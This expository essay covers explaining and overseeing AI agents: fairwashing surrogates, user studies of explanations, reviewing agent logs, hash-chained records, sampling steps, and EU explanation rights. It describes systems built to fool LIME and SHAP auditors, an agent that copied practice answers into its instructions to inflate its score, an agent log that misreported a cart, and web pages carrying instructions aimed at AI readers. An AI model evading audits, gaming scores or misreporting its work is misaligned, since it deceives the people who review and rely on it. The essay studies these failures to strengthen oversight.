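### False simplifications that help

None of these measures determines how much falsehood a reviewer should tolerate. Rudin would not use surrogates at all for high-stakes decisions. The philosopher Will Fleisher defends them in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He responds to what he calls the rationalisation objection, that a surrogate works in a completely different way from the system and so merely rationalises its decisions.

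Fleisher replies that scientists rely on models that are false in the same way. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. Real molecules have size and do attract and repel one another, but the law still helps people understand why a sealed container of gas has a higher pressure when it is hot. Leaving out details that make little difference to that question makes the important pattern easier to see. Similarly, a surrogate might show that a lending system's decisions depend mostly on income, even though the system contains no such rule.

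Causal tests support part of this defence. Méloux and colleagues' collection includes a gas of simulated particles that exert forces on each other, and they accept the ideal gas law as one explanation of it, although the law ignores those forces. The law can pass an interventional test under ordinary conditions and fail when the gas is very dense. So an idealisation can be reliable within limits that a tester can find.

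Geiger and colleagues give another reason to favour slightly inaccurate explanations. If a network solves the puzzle about pairs correctly except for one input, which it wrongly treats as a match, a perfectly faithful explanation would include that exception as part of the algorithm. The simpler, slightly false explanation, that the network checks whether each pair matches, lets us call the exception a mistake, which helps a reviewer who is looking for mistakes.

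The comparison with physics is weaker when whoever writes the explanation benefits from what it leaves out. Nobody gains much by hiding the forces between molecules, but a lender accused of discrimination has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't mention sex or race. The lender can usually choose among many surrogate models with similar fidelity.

Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called the abuse of this freedom "fairwashing" in their 2019 paper *Fairwashing*. They adapted CORELS, the algorithm that found Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest, to search for short rule lists that closely matched an unfair system's decisions but looked much fairer. The adapted algorithm found such lists for data on income and rearrest.

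A surrogate can match most of a lender's decisions and still hide a gap in approval rates between men and women. Suppose a lender considers 500 men and 500 women, and approves 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The approval rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Now take a surrogate that agrees with the lender except that it rejects 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the rejected women. It approves 250 of each, so the gap disappears, but it still agrees with the lender on 900 of the 1,000 decisions, a fidelity of 90%.

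Another surrogate with 90% fidelity could make the lender look worse than it is. If it approved 350 men and 150 women, the gap would appear to be 40 points. ProPublica's simple model of COMPAS may have made that program look worse than it was in a similar way. A surrogate with 90% fidelity can therefore show anything from no gap to one twice the real size. At 99% fidelity the range narrows to between 18 and 22 points, which is narrow enough to answer the question. The fidelity a reviewer should demand depends on how large an error would change their conclusion.

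Testing the surrogate on new cases doesn't solve the problem. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and colleagues found that misleading surrogates can also match decisions that weren't used to build them. They propose measuring the whole range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates, like the range from 0 to 40 points here.

A system's owner can still deceive an auditor who builds the surrogate, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). The altered copies that LIME makes often look unlike real cases, so a program can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues built systems that discriminated by race on real cases but applied a harmless rule to the copies, so the explanations described the harmless rule. These explanations could still have high local fidelity by LIME's own formula, which measures agreement on the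 copies.

An auditor with the lender's actual decisions can detect the gap without a surrogate by counting the approvals for men and women, which gives 60% and 40%. This rules out any account in which there is no gap, but it doesn't reveal the cause.

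## Whether people can follow the account and catch errors

A person can read an accurate account of an agent's run and still miss the agent's mistake. Suppose the Lisbon agent books a seat on Saturday instead of Friday, and step four of its account lists the Saturday booking. The traveller may read all six steps, find them clear and not notice the wrong date.

Researchers who test explanations on people measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether the traveller feels that they understand the agent, whether they can predict what it would do with another request, whether they spot its mistakes, and whether they rely on it to the right degree, accepting some bookings and checking or cancelling others. An explanation can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

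*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates two meanings of "the right degree" of reliance. Experiments commonly count reliance as appropriate if the person accepts the AI's advice when it is correct and rejects it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge it by whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given what the person could know at the time. For example, an unsure person who is right 60% of the time should trust a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where the system turns out to be wrong.

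### Two versions of a mood meter

Springer and Whittaker mostly studied the feeling of understanding. Their program, the E-meter, rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is and updates the rating as the user types. It uses a linear model with a weight for each of 600 words, trained on 6,249 diary entries by 164 people who had also rated their own moods. Its ratings are rough, with an average error of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

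The system has two versions, which run the same model. The document-level version shows only a gauge, which moves towards green for positive writing and red for negative. The word-level version also highlights each word in a colour that shows its weight.

The first study included 74 of the 100 people recruited online; the other 26 were excluded because of their answers to open-ended questions. Participants first watched animations of both versions reacting to Latin filler text, and they expected the version with word-level highlighting to be slightly more accurate than the one with the gauge (4.57 against 4.24). They then used each version while writing at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Afterwards, 37 preferred the highlighting and 37 preferred the gauge, and they trusted the two about equally.

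Thirteen people found the highlighting distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference. Others lost confidence in the program because they could now see its mistakes. One of them had written about feeling isolated, and the program marked "isolated" as unimportant. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the gauge thought it used the context of the whole text, which it could not do.

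In the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students as they used the program and analysed ten of the interviews. Half the students saw the highlighting as they typed, and the other half could open it afterwards with a button. Some wanted to see only the most emotional words. Some also objected to correct highlighting. They expected "I" to be neutral, but the model gives it a slightly negative weight, which agrees with research linking frequent use of the word to low mood. Others assumed the gauge showed the ratio of green words to red ones, and were confused when one strongly negative word outweighed several mildly positive ones.

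A companion paper reports another experiment, with 41 people who each used only one version. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, measured the gap v between a person's own rating of their writing and the rating they thought the program had given it. They then fitted an equation for how accurate people judged the program to be:

perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74v − 1.41w + 1.06vw,

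where w is 1 with highlighting and 0 without. If the program agreed with the writer (v = 0), perceived accuracy was about 7.0 with the gauge and 5.6 with the highlighting. With a gap of three points, it was about 1.8 with the gauge and 3.5 with the highlighting. The detail reassured people who thought the program had got them wrong and unsettled people who thought it had got them right.

Neither effect is necessarily good. One participant wrote that they were not thrilled, and the program counted "thrilled" as strongly positive because the model ignores negation. The participant found this fault but still concluded that the program did a good job overall. People who saw only the gauge could judge the program by little except whether they agreed with the result. Some guessed that it was measuring their typing speed.

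Springer and Whittaker's advice to start simple relies partly on hiding possible errors while users form a rough idea of how the system works. That is sensible for a mood diary, but the hidden errors may be the ones that matter to a reviewer, and someone satisfied with the gauge has little reason to ask for more. A user who mistakenly believed that the system read their writing in context could go on believing it indefinitely. The traveller is in a worse position than these writers, who at least knew how they felt, because nothing in the traveller's own experience would reveal that the agent had overlooked a cheaper flight.

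### A clear formula and a missed mistake

Showing everything from the start has problems too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features of each apartment or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The two-feature formula was

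price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each version of the model and another 250 with no model. After 10 practice apartments, they saw 12 new ones. For each, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

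People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where participants with a model did better than those without one but worse than the model itself.

The researchers showed participants two unusual apartments last. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula priced it at $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than those who could not. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. Participants with a model estimated this apartment's price less accurately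 than those without one. This comparison directly measures automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine against the evidence in front of them.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national median, had similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer affected how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, half saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less, as in the first two experiments, but with it they did about as well as people who hadn't seen the formula.

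Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, participants had also just guessed the model's high price, which may have pulled their own estimates upward. The effect of the warning supports the first explanation.

The fault was visible in the formula, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The researchers used the formula to design apartments that the model would misprice. Transparency helped the researchers, who were looking for weaknesses and had time to think, but it didn't help the participants, who were estimating one price after another. An engineer auditing an agent is more like the researchers, and a traveller approving a booking is more like the participants.

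These experiments used one simple model, one kind of task and only a few unusual cases, but they were much larger than most studies of explanations, and the harmful effect appeared in three of the four. For a reader with only a minute to spend on an account, marking the unusual event probably helps more than adding information about all the ordinary ones.

### What makes an account slow to read

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity make explanations hardest for readers. They wrote sets of rules that supposedly described a system recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The rule sets varied in length, in how many new concepts they introduced, and in how often they repeated the same terms. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation,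 to check one, or to work out whether a recommendation would change if one fact about the alien changed.

The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over an answer. New concepts added about 20 seconds to people's answer times, extra length added about 10 seconds, and repeated terms added a few seconds at most.

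People also took roughly 8 to 13 seconds longer when Lage and colleagues named a concept and defined it separately than when they wrote the whole condition into each rule, even though writing it out made the rules longer. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who struggled with the practice questions. Complexity could still cause harm in practice, for example if a busy reviewer stops reading.

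The result is awkward for stepwise accounts, which are short mainly because they use one name for a group of events. "Validated the itinerary" is only three words, but the reader has to find out which checks it covers. If the agent only compared the airports, the longer "checked that both airports matched the request" may be quicker to use.

People made the most mistakes on questions about what would happen if a fact changed, which reviewers often need to answer. For example, the user who asked which language model was more accurate needs to know whether the winner would change if blank answers counted as wrong.

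### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld argue that so many experiments on explanations have had disappointing results because most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer. In their view, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify that answer.

They collected 29 results from earlier studies in which an AI advised a person, and looked for *complementary performance*, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 24 of the 29, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Of those, 21 showed no complementary performance. The other three did, but people had done just as well with only the AI's answer and its level of confidence. All five results where the explanation did allow verification showed complementary performance.

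The pattern is striking, though Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. Verifiable tasks may also be easier for a team in other ways. The examples make the argument more convincing. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. If it claims that a film review is positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced its judgment, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may have praised the special effects but hated the film.

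The evidence people need to verify an AI's answer depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the AI claims that one is the nearest, showing the path to that exit isn't enough. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a link to the chosen Lisbon flight lets the traveller confirm that it is direct and leaves on Friday. To confirm that it is the cheapest, they also need the prices of the other flights and some reason to think that the list is complete.

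Fok and Weld go further and argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful. People often find an answer by intuition and then construct an argument that is nothing like how they found it, but that can still be a valid check on the answer. Similarly, if the traveller has a complete list of fares, they can check the agent's choice without knowing how it searched.

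The argument covers only part of a reviewer's work, as Fok and Weld acknowledge by setting aside auditing and debugging. An agent could find the cheapest flight but also send the traveller's passport number to an advertiser. Checking the flight would not reveal this, or show whether the agent would handle a company's next thousand bookings properly. Those questions are about the agent's process, and a false account of that process would be useless or harmful.

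### Finding errors in written reasoning

Written reasoning should make errors easier to catch, since a reader can check each step against the one before. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats. These included plain step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, a series of sub-questions, and a general template filled in for the problem.

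The researchers chose 27 problems on which the model had reached the right answer in every format, so that people would not prefer a format just because it had more right answers. For nine of these problems, they also made 42 flawed texts. Each contained one planted error, either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants had to find the error and identify its type.

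People preferred the plans and the sub-questions, but they were better at finding errors in the plain text. With the formats they preferred, they also marked correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they trusted those formats highly while being less willing to check them. A company that chose a format by asking its users which they liked could therefore end up with one that made errors harder to find. The texts averaged only about four steps, so the best format for a run of 2,000 events may be different.

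*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a related experiment in which people read chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws. People who noticed the flaw agreed with the model and trusted it less, while those who missed it agreed and trusted almost as much as people who read reasoning without a flaw.

Readers don't lower their trust because of a flaw they haven't seen, so high trust among readers is no evidence that the reasoning is sound. Participants were also poor at noticing missing steps, possibly because people fill gaps in an argument without realising it, as they do in ordinary conversation. A reader of "Scored both models" might likewise assume a sensible scoring rule and never wonder whether the agent used it.

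### Reviewing an agent's run

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could catch a working agent's errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 participants, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first, employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the results were:

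| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every appetiser with tuna on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the saving from annual passes to an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

In the one failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the section on appetisers, although its heading was visible on the screen. These figures count wrong results, not all of which were missed errors, since one participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable.

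The second study compared three kinds of summary for runs that had already finished. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Unlike the people in Lim and colleagues' study, they preferred the version that worked, liking the requirements summary best and the flowchart least.

The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. People found errors considerably faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface that the agent was right (g = 0.85).

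With 12 people, the small gain in accuracy could easily be chance, and the study could also have missed a moderate real improvement. The rise in misplaced confidence is larger and more worrying. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they often said it was because the agent's process had been reasonable. A summary of the process can hide a mistake in carrying it out. For example, "Searched the recipe site for tuna appetisers" describes a sensible plan but doesn't show whether the agent scrolled down.

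Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted as they watched the agent work. Reviewers who haven't yet decided what counts as correct can't tell whether a result is correct, even with a perfect record.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) report better results on an easier task. Their program, also called AgentGUI, displays an agent's run in several ways, including a feed of its actions and a chart of how it spent its time. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, viewing one in AgentGUI and the other in the Hermes Dashboard, an existing viewer with the same kinds of information. With AgentGUI they averaged 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and got 93% right instead of 80%. All eight were faster with AgentGUI on questions about how the agent had spent its time.

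One person scored only 50% with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard's average would have been about 84%. More importantly, the quiz included guidance on where to find the relevant information, so the study measured how quickly people could look up a fact when they already knew what to look for.

Reviewing a log without guiding questions could be different. In one run, the agent was supposed to write instructions that would help a model answer medical questions. It copied the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which broke the rules of the task, and the score was 100% on those questions and 42% on the real test. Zhao and colleagues knew about the cheating when they wrote the quiz. Their study did not test whether someone reading the log without the quiz questions would notice it.

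Suh and colleagues tested Atlas, which displays an agent's run as a tree of decisions, with 14 researchers. Each researcher supplied two research goals for an agent to work on, then had 20 minutes to review each run, one in Atlas and the other in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median workload was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 without it.

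The chat window contained the same transcript, including the options the agent had rejected, but people struggled to find those options there. This supports Heald's point that disclosure is not enough if the audience can't use it. However, all these results are people's own ratings, and Suh and colleagues say the ratings do not establish that Atlas makes anyone better at verification. The participants' habits suggest that a display has to work for people who skim. Thirteen of the 14 normally skimmed an agent's output for the parts that looked important, and only two read it from beginning to end.

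Six of them then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data. Reviewers need to catch this kind of error, but this is a single case, and nobody counted the errors that the six missed.

### How much error-catching to expect

Even trained people with plenty of time disagree about where an agent went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators looked for errors at each step of long agent runs and had to give evidence for each one. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.538, which researchers usually call moderate. Judging whether a whole run succeeded seems easier. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged runs by three computer-use agents against a list of requirements, and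 pairs of students reached a kappa between 0.77 and 0.88.

The two projects used different runs and instructions, so the gap between these figures is only suggestive, but it fits the other evidence that people do better when they can compare a result with explicit requirements. If experts can't agree on which steps are wrong, researchers also can't fairly mark participants' answers in error-catching experiments. Planting known errors, as Lim and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

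Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of planted errors with one display and 70% with another. If each person reviews one run, researchers need about 90 people per display for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if everyone used both displays on several runs, but a study with eight, 12 or 14 people can reliably detect only large effects. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could recruit 250 people per version because anyone can guess the price of an apartment, and they paid each participant $2.50 or less. Reviewing a research agent's run takes much longer and requires someone who knows the subject.

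## Joining the simple account to the full record for different reviewers

Most people who rely on an agent have neither the time nor the training to read its log. A few have both, and the same run may have to satisfy everyone. Raza, Radwan and colleagues, in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, list five groups who need to see inside agents: end users, developers, auditors, regulators and third parties. No single account suits them all, but a designer can stack several, so that a short one opens onto more detail and finally onto the raw record. For the Lisbon booking, the layers might be:

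1. the result beside the request: Friday, direct, €84, one payment
2. the six-step account
3. the log events behind each step, with every tool call next to its result
4. the pages the agent fetched, its instructions and its written reasoning
5. everything needed to replay the run, including the weights, the tokens and the random numbers

The traveller may read only the first layer. A developer trying to find out why a date is wrong would start with the third. An auditor who wants to confirm which model ran needs the fifth, which the company may refuse to show anyone else.

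Interface designers call this progressive disclosure. Its main weakness, as with Springer and Whittaker's mood meter, is that a satisfied user has little reason to ask for more. The first layer therefore has to include whatever would make a sensible person open the next one. If one airline's site failed to load, the failure should appear beside the price, even though it makes the result look less tidy.

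Omissions are harder to deal with because each link starts from a statement, so an event that the account leaves out has no link to click. A program can help by matching events in the log to steps in the account and showing how many it matched. If the six steps cover 142 of the 150 events, the display can list the other eight as unexplained. This would reveal a stray second payment, but not the line of code that skipped blank answers in the comparison of two language models, because that line is part of an event that the account does cover.

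Raza and colleagues propose a standard record for agents, the Minimal Explanation Packet, to serve several of these purposes. It covers the agent from its specification to the outcome, with integrity checks along the way.

### Making the link trustworthy

A pointer is useful only if it leads to the original evidence, which is why Sun and colleagues' Behavior Graph stores each piece of evidence with its location. The reader also needs to know that nobody has changed the evidence since. A common method is to compute a fingerprint, or hash, for each event: a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each fingerprint also takes in the one before it,

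h_i = H(e_i, h_{i−1}),

where e_i is event number i and H is the function that computes the fingerprint. Suppose someone edits event 12 of 150 to hide a payment. The fingerprint of event 12 changes, and so do the 138 after it. If the company sent the last fingerprint to an outsider when the run ended, anyone can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

The chain protects a record from the moment the outsider receives the fingerprint. It can't show that the record was true to begin with, so it matters who could write to the log during the run. A coding agent can usually create, edit and delete files on the computer where it works. If its log is one of those files, the agent could damage it, perhaps by accident during a clean-up. The usual remedy is to have the surrounding program send each event to another machine, where the agent has no permission to write.

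Even then, the log covers only what passes through that program. If the agent writes a script that contacts websites, the log may contain the command that started the script but nothing about what the script sent. Other parties' records can fill some of these gaps. The airline and the bank each have their own record of the Lisbon booking, and two payments will appear on the traveller's statement whatever the agent reported.

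The account should also come from something other than the agent, since agents' own reports are often unfaithful. A separate model that works from the log can at least check the agent's claims before repeating them. But if the log includes the agent's written reasoning, the second model may present a rationalisation as fact. The log may also include a web page the agent fetched, with instructions aimed at any AI system that reads it, including the one writing the account. Two models with similar training may also overlook the same things. For example, both might omit skipped blanks as too ordinary to mention.

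An ordinary program avoids these problems for anything it can count or copy, such as payments, deleted files and web addresses. It is probably safest for a program to supply those facts and a model to write the sentences around them, with a mark showing the reader which is which.

### Choosing which steps to read

A reviewer with a trustworthy record still has to decide how much of it to read. Suppose a run has 400 steps, two of which are bad, and the reviewer picks 40 at random. The chance of missing both is

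(360/400) × (359/399) ≈ 0.81,

so the reviewer has about a 19% chance of finding at least one bad step, and about a 1% chance of finding both. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read 311 steps, more than three-quarters of the run. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises a bad step on sight. If they recognise only half of them, the 19% falls to about 10%.

Random checks work much better across many runs. If the agent makes the same two mistakes in every run, reading 40 steps from each of 20 runs gives a 98.5% chance of finding at least one of them. A company can use such checks to learn how often its agent makes common mistakes, but they provide very little assurance about any one run.

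Alternatively, a reviewer can read only the consequential steps: payments, deletions, messages to other people, and code that discards data. Suppose a program flags 20 of the 400 steps and has an 80% chance of flagging each of the two bad ones, independently of the other. A reviewer who reads only those 20 has a 96% chance of finding at least one bad step while reading half as much.

That figure depends on who lists the kinds of steps that count as consequential. If the list covers neither of the bad steps, a reviewer who reads only the flagged steps will miss both. An agent that picks its own important steps may leave out choices it made by habit, and an agent with something to hide could pick harmless ones. It is safer for someone who would be harmed by a mistake to write the list before the run begins. The traveller would probably choose the date, the airports, the price and the number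 of payments.

A reviewer can also split the work by reading the 20 flagged steps and 20 random ones from the remaining 380. If the list has failed completely, this still gives a 10% chance of finding a bad step. That chance is low, but the agent can't influence the random sample, provided the record is fixed before anyone draws it.

### What each source can establish

Some claims about a run need a different source, no matter how carefully the reviewer reads. The table separates the trajectory, or log, from the internal record of the model's computation.

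| Claim | Internal record | Trajectory | Stepwise account | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model produced this output | Yes, through replay or a cryptographic proof | No, it only names a model | No | No |
| The agent took this action | Only that the model requested it | Yes, if it includes the result and the agent could not edit it | Only through a pointer to the log | No, it shows an intention at most |
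| This consideration caused the action | Sometimes, by changing activations and rerunning the model | Only with new runs in which the consideration is changed | No, it offers a hypothesis | Some evidence, but it may be a rationalisation |
| The account omits nothing important | It contains everything the model computed, but nobody can search it for unknown problems | Only for kinds of event that someone knows to look for | No | No |
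| The system will act the same way next time | Only for identical inputs and settings, apart from proofs about very small models | One run can't show this; many runs give a rate for similar conditions | No | No, though it may suggest what to test |

The stepwise account proves almost nothing by itself, but it shows a reader which claims to check and where to look. For example, a traveller who reads "booked Friday's 07:10 flight" can confirm it with one click. A claim about what the account leaves out has no good source, because the reader would have to search the whole run to check it.

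Identifying what caused an agent's decision often requires an experiment. To find out whether a hotel advertisement influenced the choice of flight, a developer could repeat the search several times with the advertisement on the page and several times without it. This test takes some effort, but an outside auditor could also run it because it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

### Reliability in place of insight

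The claim about next time matters most to someone deciding whether to keep using an agent, and it may seem to be the claim that least requires knowing how the agent works. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, develops this thought into a theory he calls computational reliabilism. On his view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it, whether or not anyone can trace how. He compares this to trusting a microscope, which people rely on because its design applies the laws of optics, its user knows what to look for, and other scientists can dispute what the user reports.

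Durán looks for three types of evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, so a good track record alone is not enough. The first is technical performance, such as how well the outputs match real data. The second is how far the design draws on established theory and expert knowledge. The third is social, and includes other people trying to replicate the results and arguing about them. For a booking agent, the equivalents might be a test on 1,000 past requests, rules written by someone who understands how airlines set fares, and a review by people outside the company.

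Some failures support his view. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of faults in its software. Its makers had not validated the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup to stop a software fault from hurting someone. An inspector could have noticed all of this without following the software's calculations.

Durán's main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from more than 1,850 ID photos. It was right about 95% of the time, but only 48% when they retrained it with random labels, which suggested that overfitting alone did not explain the original result. Durán argues that tracing how the network reached a label would give nobody a reason to believe the label, because crime depends on laws and social circumstances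 that no photograph shows. The system would fail his indicators because it leaves out what experts know about crime.

Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of explanations could use them to show that the network in the example ignored everything relevant. A reviewer who learned that the network relied on the curve of a person's mouth would have good reason to distrust it.

The more serious objection is that past reliability may not carry over to new conditions. Suppose an agent gets 99% of bookings right on sites that show the full fare and 60% right on sites that add baggage fees at the end. If the sites with late fees account for 5% of its bookings, it succeeds about 97% of the time. If airlines redesign their sites and that share rises to half, its success rate drops to about 80%, although nobody has changed the agent. A developer who knows that the agent compares the first price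 on each page can predict the drop, rather than learning about it from customers as someone with only the record would.

Durán accepts part of this. He defines reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs across "an appropriate range of cases", and treats every judgement of reliability as provisional. He also acknowledges Humphreys's worry about serious errors that are too rare to affect the statistics. But it is hard to know where the appropriate range ends, and some insight into the process is often the best guide to that.

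Companies also replace the model behind an agent, sometimes without telling its users, and the old model's track record is weak evidence of how reliable the new one is. So even a reviewer who cares only about reliability needs a way to confirm which model produced the track record.

### What a refused customer can ask for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A dispute over a phone contract has tested what that explanation must contain. An Austrian operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and gave her a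 score that showed her credit was very good.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information the firm owed her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would get the same value. The expert also listed scores the firm had produced with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. For a credit score, this comes close to full transparency.

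The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor "the detailed description of all the steps in automated decision-making" is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation (paragraph 59). A company that answered a customer's complaint by sending an agent's whole log, with every step described, would presumably fail this test.

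The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), reports the point about algorithms but omits the one about steps. The summary is accurate, but a reader who relied on it might conclude that a complete list of steps would satisfy the law. The full judgment is one click away, but readers may not realise they need it.

The customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. The complexity of the system is no excuse for withholding it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. She needs this explanation because she has a right to contest the decision and can't do so properly without knowing the reasons for it. The judges also compared translations of the law. Some versions of the word "meaningful" stress usefulness or relevance, others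 stress importance, and the English and German words can also imply that the information is easy to understand. The court decided that these meanings complement one another, which brings the legal standard close to effective transparency.

The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must match what the firm did. If the firm calculated one score for the operator and gave the customer another, it has to explain the difference. The Vienna court had also asked whether the customer must receive enough information to check the explanation herself, but the ruling does not grant her that.

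Langenbucher and Bauer warn in *Explaining Credit Scores* that if only the firm can run the model, only the firm can say what would have changed the result, and it can choose the examples that flatter it. Suppose either having one fewer credit card or living in a different postcode would have got the customer her contract. The firm could tell her about the card but not the postcode. The explanation would be true, and neither she nor an independent observer could easily detect the omission. Langenbucher and Bauer therefore want a neutral body, perhaps a regulator, to inspect the model directly and produce standard explanations.

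They also criticise the court for denying consumers the formula, since experts could have simplified it for them. This may read too much into paragraph 59, where the court says that a formula is not an adequate explanation but does not say that nobody else may see it. Elsewhere, the judgment requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The court also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

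The result is a layered system in which the individual gets an explanation and an official gets more of the record when there is a dispute. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, traces this idea to the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who calls it qualified transparency. Nannini also reports that deeper access achieves little if the regulator lacks the expertise to use it.

### The AI Act and its dates

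The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for different readers of information about "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these systems are products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws in the Act's Annex I. Others have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. An agent that books holidays would not normally be high-risk.

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Such a log is much closer to a trajectory than to a record of every activation. The article does not require the log to be kept where the system cannot access it.

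Article 13 is for deployers, the organisations that use a system. It requires the system to be transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also requires instructions that explain, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system from Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that these explanations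 must let people challenge decisions effectively, which is also how the Court of Justice reads the GDPR.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the EU's rules on high-risk systems. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Article | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13, for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
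| 12 and 13, for products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

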